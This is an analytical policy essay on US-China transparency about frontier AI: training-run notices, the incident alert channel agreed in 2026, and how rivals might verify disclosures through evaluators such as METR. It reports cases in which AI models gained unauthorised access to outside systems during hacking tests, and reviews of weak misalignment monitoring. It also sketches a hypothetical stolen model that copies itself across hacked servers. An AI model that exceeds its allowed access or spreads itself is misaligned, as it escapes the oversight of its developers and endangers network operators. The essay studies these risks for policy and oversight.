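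One objection to quarterly notices was that three months is a long time in AI. Suppose that on 20 April a developer discovered a training method three times as efficient as its old one. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, and its answers to the department's questions might not arrive until the middle of August. Even then, the discovery might not come up, because the triggers for reporting were large training runs and computing clusters. The think tank IAPS recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that the department also request reports between the quarterly dates to catch rapid breakthroughs. It also wanted a voluntary way for company staff and outsiders to report, and suggested that the department might pass safety-critical information on to others who needed it.

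The department's stated purpose for the reports was to make sure that the American defense industry had access to powerful and reliable models, not to reassure a rival. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the reports, forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national defense". The president would have had to decide this before officials could show the notices to Beijing.

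President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department never finalized the rule it had proposed to carry out that order, though Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the rule's title that September. Trump's order of June 2026 provides only for a voluntary review shortly before release, which is too late to reveal much about plans.

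### Proposals since the employees' letter

Interest in development plans revived in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

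The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a response in August. It found evidence that AI was taking over AI research. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement in about the time two human researchers took to achieve 23 percent. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR projected that AI would do more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. The institute was less sure how much this would speed up progress. At the time, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration.

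Much of the information that could settle such questions is inside the companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the institute's report, group what they want disclosed into five categories:

- **The science of AI progress:** for example, how much of the improvement comes from larger training runs, better data or better algorithms.
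- **AI's skill at research tasks:** how well models write and debug code, choose and run experiments, and manage a research project.
- **Each company's progress toward automation:** how it divides its computing power between tasks, how much goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people, how often people review the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.
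- **Risk management and incidents:** what the company does about the dangers of automated research, and what has gone wrong.
- **Model behavior specifications:** the documents that set out the values and principles a company trains its models to follow.

A worried rival would learn most from the third category. If an American company published the gap between its internal and public models every month, Chinese officials would no longer have to guess its size. But they would also see how quickly the company was pulling ahead and which uses of computing power were producing results.

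Fist and colleagues consider the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable. They argue that leading companies in both countries probably understand the general science already, so publishing it would not change the balance between them. That is plausible, but a rival would gain little reassurance from facts it already knew. For facts about individual companies, they argue instead that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. They don't explain what Beijing might do with those facts, although they would keep some breakthroughs out of public view.

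They also oppose a legal duty to disclose most of this information. They would rather return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data. Voluntary disclosure works poorly between rivals because a company whose research is accelerating fastest has the most to lose by publishing, and outsiders could not distinguish its silence from any other company's. To learn more about Chinese developers, Fist and colleagues want US intelligence agencies to collect more on laboratory executives, researchers and computer systems. If only American companies published this information, the Chinese government could read about American research, while the US government would depend on spying to learn about Chinese research.

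They do support legal duties on risk management and incidents. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This requirement could cover a breakthrough that needed no new building and no unusually large training run, though the developer would have to judge what counts as material.

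The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation went further in October, proposing that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

### A notice for a training run

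Rival governments could also exchange a short notice before each large training run, much as Washington and Moscow do before a missile launch. Suppose that an American developer plans to train a model for two months on a site the size of Colossus 2, at 40 percent of the site's theoretical speed. The run would take about 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations, or 46 times the trigger in the 2024 proposal. The notice might look like this. The start date and site correspond to the date and launch area in a missile notice, while the fields on planned computing and the protection of the weights draw on the 2024 proposal:

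| Field | Example entry | Could the developer answer truthfully beforehand? | Would it help a competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and contact | Company A, with a number that someone answers day and night | Yes | No |
| Start date | 1 March, give or take a week | Yes | A little |
| Site | A data center in Tennessee | Yes, though a run may use several sites | A little, if the tenant was secret |
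| Planned computing | Between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations | Roughly | Somewhat: it suggests the cost |
| Type of model | General-purpose | Yes | A little |
| End date | Early May | Only as an estimate | Yes: it hints at the release date |
| Method and data | A new training method and its data sources | Mostly, but plans change | Yes, greatly |
| Protection of the weights | Who has access, and how | Yes | Mainly thieves |
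| Expected capabilities | Better at hacking than the current model | No, only as a forecast | Yes |
| Internal use | AI research from June | Only as an intention | Yes |

In a notice about a planned model, the expected capabilities would correspond to the impact area in a missile test notice. Engineers can calculate where a test warhead should land before they launch it, but a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it after training. Even an honest forecast in the notice could therefore badly mislead the other side.

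The first five fields are the easiest to exchange. Chinese officials would learn from them that a large run was coming, roughly how large it was and whom to call about it, but not whether the new model was dangerous. The developer could send a second notice with test results when the run ended, and an extra one if it changed its plans substantially, which would partly answer the objection to quarterly reports. But a developer could improve an existing model through many smaller rounds of training, none large enough to require a notice.

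The two governments might also disagree about how large a training run should trigger a notice. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 31 hours, while Horinger would need about 18 days. If the trigger were 10²⁶, American developers might have to send notices every few days, and Chinese officials could struggle to pick out the important ones. Raising it to 10²⁷ would make notices rarer, but a run of that size would take about 13 days at Colossus 2 and six months at Horinger. China would then receive many more notices than it sent, unless its developers combined several sites. The governments could avoid a fixed number by asking each developer to announce its three largest runs of the year. That rule would not go out of date as data centers grew, but developers would have to know early in the year which runs would be their largest.

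## The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and in September 2026 they said they would set up a direct line for these warnings, the alert channel. It would give officials a regular route for information that now reaches the other capital mainly through press reports, company websites and spies. The two countries have no agreement to announce training runs to each other.

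### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that their experts should meet. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists officials from five Chinese ministries and agencies and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American delegation complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and said the two sides needed to keep lines of communication open. The statement did not announce a new line of communication. A year later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the talks modest. The clearest achievement of that period was the presidents' agreement in November 2024 that humans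 should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, which the White House had not formally announced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower goal, a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

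Bessent expected discussions on the protocol to start within four to eight weeks, but they took longer. In September, two sources told Reuters that AI talks were planned for the middle of the month and would be the first of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. A White House official denied that any such meeting was planned (GDN Online, *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*). That month, Bessent also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

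On 20 September, after a weekend of talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

Xi then came to Washington, and the governments published their agreements on 25 and 26 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the American text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese text, which lists AI as the seventh item. In both texts, the governments establish a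 dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The American and Chinese texts differ in two small ways. The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not use it. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

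Bessent discussed the channel again in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to establish it. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarizes the text released by the Treasury, lists it among the things the two sides "expect" to do, along with exchanging methods for testing models before release. By either account, the channel had not yet been set up.

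Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. Xinhua's account mentions neither military decisions nor the alert channel. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

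### What the two governments left open

The September texts commit the governments to a channel but do not describe it. On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview filled the gaps. Four matters were therefore still open in the governments' public accounts:

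- **Triggers:** which events call for an alert, and whether a near miss is one of them.
- **Staffing:** which agency sends and receives alerts, and whether technical experts are on duty at night.
- **Content:** what an alert must contain, such as the name of the model or the way it got out.
- **Follow-up:** whether the receiving government may ask questions, and whether the sender must answer.

The governments may have settled some of this in private. They could keep a duty officer's telephone number secret without harm, but not the criteria for an alert, because developers have to know what counts as an incident to tell their government in time.

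A channel for "incidents" would also not obviously oblige the United States to tell China about discoveries such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found that autumn. Those discoveries involved no malfunction or attack, but Chinese banks and ministries may depend on the same cryptography.

The people who negotiated the channel may not run it. Bessent heads a finance ministry, and He Lifeng is responsible for economic policy. The same Chinese text promises a separate memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, but does not explain how the two arrangements would work together. If an AI agent disabled a radar station, officials would have to decide which channel to use.

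### Earlier lines that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing already have two hotlines: one between their leaders, in place since 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link, which their defense ministries agreed on in 2008. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026), a preview of research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how these lines performed when needed.

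China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, by mistake according to the US government, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001. It also left the defense line idle when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, though it never formally suspended the line. Even when relations are good, a call on the defense line requires 48 hours' notice, which is slow for incidents involving software that can spread around the world in seconds.

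The two militaries also have a forum for preventing accidents, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The agreement did not prevent the Hainan collision, but the two sides used it that September to discuss how to avoid another. China cancelled the meetings after Pelosi's visit and resumed them in April 2024. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also for IAPS, Godek and Elmgren take the agreement as a model. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can keep such a dialogue going if they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in it.

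Elmgren and Koh want a new channel partly because the old ones are slow, lack specialists and have no agreed procedures for AI. Money and planning can fix those faults. Elmgren and Koh also hope to make the channel more resilient to political quarrels, which is harder. In 1999 and 2001 China had a working telephone line, but its leaders chose not to answer while they were angry or had not yet settled their position. They could do the same if an AI accident happened during a dispute over Taiwan.

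A technical alert may work better than a call between leaders. A president sends a political message by taking a call, whereas a duty officer can read a written notice without conceding anything. Washington kept sending launch notices to Moscow after Russia suspended New START, but the two countries had routinely exchanged such notices for 35 years. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for a similar habit of talking between Washington and Beijing before they need it.

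### A narrow channel and a standing dialogue

The channel that Elmgren and Koh propose would carry only technical facts about an incident, not accusations, shared intelligence or arguments about AI policy. Participation would be voluntary. Only the United States and China would take part, because they lead in frontier AI and more members would bring more agendas. They would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep staff in practice.

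Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Because the event only has to endanger life or property, a government could send a warning before anyone was hurt. Slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines, would not count. The channel would cover theft by third parties, loss of control and accidents that cross borders, but not attacks clearly traced to a state.

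The channel would have three tiers, which would determine when officials use it and how it works in each case. Elmgren and Koh draw here on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The distinction is useful because the three activities need different people. Engineers can discuss a new type of escape at a monthly meeting, but a warning about an escape in progress must reach someone at any hour, and containing it may require both governments to contact companies immediately.

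The State Department could run the American side of the channel with help from CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI knows the developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and has the technical staff that the ministry lacks. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, so that a warning would reach experts immediately. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a political dispute, as in 2022.

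Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would be a larger institution with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents;
2. regularly sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian fields. Existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous ship that comes too close to another. The dialogue would be introduced in phases.

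The two designs can work together. A notification channel needs definitions, and someone has to negotiate them. A review after each incident would also show whether the alert came in time and contained useful information. But the larger body has more parts for a government to cancel, and Godek and Elmgren make a narrow scope a condition for success.

### Triggers expressed in numbers

A third proposal tries to replace judgment with figures. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is a short, unsigned and undated draft on a personal website, with no institutional backing. It probably dates from the first half of 2025, because it refers to a Chinese counterpart of the US AI Safety Institute founded in February 2025 and to the US institute itself, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI that June. The draft still deserves attention because the governments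 have published no figures of their own.

Under the draft, a government should send a report within 48 hours if an AI system causes death or serious harm to more than one person, economic losses above $200,000, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The report would include a model card and describe the failure, its impact, whether it is contained, and what will happen next. A joint group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

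| Feature | The channel agreed in September | Elmgren and Koh | The unsigned draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Incidents", with no public definition | Danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response | Harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000 or an hour's disruption |
| Who runs it | Not public | Foreign ministries with technical agencies | National contact points, ideally AI safety institutes |
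| Content | Not public | Technical facts, without blame | Model card, failure, impact, containment and follow-up |
| Is it voluntary? | Not public | Yes | Yes |
| After an alert | Not public | No enforceable commitments | Review by developers from both countries |

Numbers are easier to apply than a phrase such as "large-scale", and an official who sends a report can point to the rule if colleagues object. But these numbers are very low. The $200,000 threshold is one five-thousandth of the $1 billion that counts as a catastrophe in California. A trading program that lost a bank $300,000 would qualify if it ran on a frontier model, even if the loss affected no foreigners. Washington and Beijing could exchange reports about ordinary business failures, which would make reports of serious incidents harder to spot.

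The figures would also miss some of the most useful warnings, because all three measure damage that has already happened. Shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents caused an outage inside OpenAI. The draft would not have called for a report of that outage unless it was costly. Elmgren and Koh's definition could have covered it, but only if an official had recognized the danger and judged that it needed a large-scale response.

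A better rule might combine the two approaches by requiring an alert for some events, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights, whatever the damage, and leaving the rest to officials' judgment. Both proposals instead keep all reporting voluntary to make it acceptable, so a lack of alerts would not show that there had been no incidents.

### What the talks are for

Specialists disagree about what the wider talks should achieve. An analysis from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, emphasizes the exchange of information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, sees the talks mainly as crisis management. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, focuses on whether they can produce constraints on both sides.

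Each purpose calls for different participants and a different measure of success. To exchange information, engineers could compare testing methods every month, which would be worthwhile even if no accident ever happened. Crisis management needs few meetings but a line that someone always answers. Constraints would require negotiators with the authority to make concessions, and a way to check that the other side had made its own. An alert channel contributes most to crisis management. It could help with constraints only indirectly, by giving each government some experience of whether the other tells the truth.

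Trump's position makes constraints on AI development unlikely for now. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and at Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described would constrain how armed forces use AI but would not slow any developer. Brookings has continued to look for more modest steps, including at a discussion it hosted in October, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

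Chinese officials describe a broader purpose than Bessent's alerts. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *Always under human control* (2026). *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by scholars at a Fudan University research center in Shanghai, had already credited the Beijing summit with helping to make the treatment of AI issues more pragmatic.

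Others in China suspected American motives. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to China's AI partnerships with 28 countries, formed in July, and expected more American controls on Chinese AI. In May, Bessent had said instead that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

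Each side may expect concessions for taking part if it believes the other needs the talks more. Elmgren and Koh identify this as a main American concern, since China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier mechanisms. They argue that neither government will use the channel as leverage if both feel about equally threatened. They see signs of this shared sense of threat in Washington's reaction to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted hacking model, and in China's decision to list AI security in its 2025 emergency plan.

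Governments that fear the same accident can still bargain over the channel. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Beijing's obvious move would be to offer to staff the channel properly if Washington relaxed those limits. It could also join without conditions and stop answering later, with few consequences, because the channel is not binding. A narrow channel offers some protection against the first tactic, since a government can hardly demand much for agreeing to read messages, but less against the second.

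### A stolen model, from detection to Beijing

Suppose that criminals copy the weights of an unreleased American model. They run it on hacked servers in several countries, where it breaks into more servers and installs copies of itself. On a Friday morning in winter, the developer's engineers notice that a large file left the company two days earlier. The model is by then running on 100 servers, and the number doubles every six hours. If both governments had adopted something like Elmgren and Koh's design, a warning might travel as follows:

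1. **Friday, 9 a.m. in Washington:** The engineers discover the theft. The warning could stall here for weeks if the company's monitoring misses the transfer.
2. **Friday, 3 p.m.:** The company calls CAISI. Its lawyers might prefer to wait, because California does not require a report of a theft that has injured nobody.
3. **Friday evening:** CAISI and the State Department ask the intelligence agencies who the thieves are. The agencies may not know, and may want to watch the thieves before alerting anyone.
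4. **Saturday, 9 a.m.:** Senior officials approve a message to China. They could argue for days over how much to say about the model.
5. **Saturday, 10 p.m. in Beijing:** The message arrives at the same moment, since Beijing is 13 hours ahead. The foreign ministry's duty officer may not understand how urgent it is.
6. **Sunday, 10 a.m. in Beijing:** Experts at the Cyberspace Administration read it and begin to warn Chinese network operators.

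Even without any serious delay, the warning has taken 36 hours to get from the engineers to the Chinese experts, and the model has spread from 100 servers to 6,400. If the company had been able to alert both governments' experts on Friday at 3 p.m., the model would have been running on 200 servers at that point. If a government used the whole 48 hours allowed by the unsigned draft, counted from detection, the model would be on 25,600 servers by the time the government warned its rival. But the draft counts from the incident, and if that means the theft, the deadline would have passed before the engineers finished their first meeting.

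The third step is the most likely to stop the message altogether. Elmgren and Koh propose handling attacks clearly traced to a state through other mechanisms, but on Friday evening nobody knows whether a state is involved. If the file went to an address in China, some officials will suspect the Chinese government and argue that a warning would only tell the thief that the company has noticed. If they wait and their suspicion is wrong, an American model may reach a Chinese hospital before any American explanation does. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand to send a first alert within hours, without naming a suspect.

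That first alert would still need enough detail for a Chinese network operator to block the model. The operator would need the addresses of the infected servers, a way to recognize the model's files, and the software flaws it uses to get in. American officials could share the addresses at little risk, but they would hesitate to share the flaws, which Chinese hackers could use against unpatched American networks. If the theft had happened at a Chinese company, its engineers would face a similar obstacle, because Chinese law forbids them to share undisclosed flaws with most people abroad.

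The last step depends on people who, like the Russian radar crews in 1995, are not automatically informed of agreements between foreign ministries. The duty officer would have to know whom to contact at the Cyberspace Administration, and the experts there would need the authority to warn hospitals and power companies on a Sunday without waiting for political approval. If Washington had announced an arms sale to Taiwan that week, the duty officer might have orders not to reply, and American officials would not know whether anyone had read the message.

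## Whether a rival can check a disclosure

Officials would be more confident in judging a report about a rival's AI if they could inspect the system themselves, as inspectors did with nuclear weapons under New START. But an inspection thorough enough to expose a lie may also reveal information that would help an attacker. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

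### The trade-off between openness and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could arm in secret, and state A wants to be sure that it does not. A rewards B for restraint, for instance with better terms in a dispute, and withdraws the reward if it catches B arming. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B would rather comply. But it must not reveal so much about B's defenses that A would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If A needs more openness than B can safely allow, the two states will not reach a deal.

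How much A needs to see depends on how fast B could arm. Suppose that new weapons would be worth 50 to B, that an attempt to build them takes resources worth 1, and that A's reward is worth 20. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, B can expect to gain 4 by cheating (10 percent of 50, minus 1), before counting any loss of the reward. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapons, or if A detects the attempt earlier. To deter B, the chance of losing the reward must be at least 20 percent, so A must be able to detect about 11 percent of attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance of success were 30 percent, A would have to detect about 57 percent. AI could require a high detection rate, since automated research might turn a small lead into a large one within months.

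The obstacle to a deal is that monitoring a state's compliance can also expose other secrets kept in the same place. If monitoring revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the state could open up until its rival was satisfied. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them, and this contributed to the war of 2003.

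Coe and Vaynman wrote about limits on weapons, but much the same problem arises when a state only promises to report. The state can cheat by leaving something out, and its rival still has to look around to find the omission.

The trade-off between verifying a disclosure and protecting secrets is severe for AI. A New START inspector could count reentry vehicles but not remove them. Someone with access to a model's weights could copy the whole model, and the owner might not notice because the original would still be there. The same model may also have both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control almost always failed when outsiders could not tell military from civilian uses and the technology was so widespread that inspecting it would expose much else. They expect AI to fall into this "dead zone".

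One proposal is that states manage what others do with a technology instead of what they possess, even though a state can then respond only after the damage is done. This approach favors reports on incidents over reports on capabilities. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital network, the hospital has its own evidence to compare with the disclosing government's account.

The trade-off may also be harder for one side. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, because inspectors would learn less that isn't already public. By that standard, the United States could open its data centers more easily than China. But American developers are ahead, so they may have more to lose from theft.

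### Which facts are dangerous to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four risks of joint safety research. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let the rival do harm, such as by planting a back door. They judged that researching verification and writing shared protocols were safer than building shared infrastructure or evaluating models together. For example, two governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident without revealing anything about their models.

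Evaluations are riskier because testers use special techniques to get a model's best performance. For example, asking models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A tester who explained such a technique to a rival would help the rival improve its own models. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so Chinese experts might judge differently what is safe to share.

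The same concerns apply to disclosures. In the table, theft means copying the model itself, imitation means building a similar one, and targeting means attacking a site or network.

| Disclosure | Helps theft? | Helps imitation? | Helps targeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that an incident has happened | No | No | No |
| Details of an unfixed software flaw | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Test scores | No | A little: they give a goal to aim for | No |
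| Techniques for getting the best performance | No | Yes | No |
| Total computing capacity | No | A little | No |
| Layout and power supply of a data center | Somewhat | No | Yes |
| Training methods and data | No | Yes | No |
| How the developer protects the weights | Yes | No | Somewhat |

Sharing a test score is fairly harmless, but sharing the evidence that would convince a rival of it (the model, tools and techniques) is risky. Safety methods can be easier to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A reliable way to keep AI agents inside a test environment might be similarly safe to share.

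### Four means of checking

A government that doubts a disclosure could use four means of checking it, and each would support a different claim.

| Means | Claim it can support | What it exposes | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | A model behaves as its developer reported | Whatever the evaluators see | Yes, at some American companies |
| Satellites and other intelligence | A large data center exists and has roughly a certain capacity | Only what the owner fails to hide | Yes |
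| Monitoring of chips and data centers | Declared chips are where the owner says and do what the owner says | The site's equipment, security and perhaps methods | Inspections could begin now, but continuous monitoring is still immature |
| Hardware proofs | One agreed fact, such as the size of the largest training run | Ideally, only that fact | Not to the standard that rivals would need |

### What outside evaluators have found

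Outside evaluators can see information that a company would not publish. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Two of these companies later gave evaluators longer-term access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team, and that it had given them company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analyses, but it can redact confidential information. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings,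 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, show what such access adds. The report assesses Mythos 5 and a model it calls only "Model 2". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether the models might pursue aims their developer did not intend. They worked under older terms and had only the internal version of the report to go on. Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review, but it redacted nothing. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version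 also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a Chinese analyst reading that version would have had too favorable a picture.

With fuller access, METR then examined whether AI was taking over Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

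*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss. Beijing would like to know few things more than how fast AI is accelerating research at a leading company. The evidence that could convince Beijing is also what Anthropic has most reason to withhold, as Coe and Vaynman's argument would predict.

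An evaluator can also help a company discover its own mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found some that the search had missed, and that these revealed a fourth incident. The July disclosure was therefore incomplete, though it may have been honest. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

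Evaluators also create risks because they hold secrets that others may want. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Would Beijing trust an American evaluator?

A rival probably cannot check a disclosure on the questions that matter most. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Those researchers would have little reason to see an American nonprofit working inside Anthropic differently. American officials would presumably be just as wary of a Chinese evaluator at DeepSeek.

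Chinese officials might still believe some of METR's findings. They can find criticism of Anthropic's monitoring credible for the reason Fearon gave, because it hurts the American side by embarrassing an American company. A finding that Anthropic had no secret model far ahead of its public ones would be much less convincing, because the US government would want China to believe it whether or not it was true.

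China could ask to send its own evaluators, but American companies would show them less. West Germany faced a similar choice in 1967, when its officials feared that the Soviet Union would place industrial spies among the international inspectors of civilian nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe explain that West Germany could accept inspections because they would show the Soviet Union that it was not building a bomb, while revealing little about the rest of its military power. An inspector with access to a frontier model could learn far more than an inspector at a nuclear plant.

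Chinese experts could write a test and watch METR run it at Anthropic, without having access to the model, and American experts could do the same in China. Each side would have to trust that the model being tested was the one it had asked about, and its tests would reveal to the other side what it was worried about.

### What satellites and spies can find

Intelligence gathering needs no permission, so it avoids the dispute over access. The great powers could limit battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections because their intelligence services could recognize a warship under construction.

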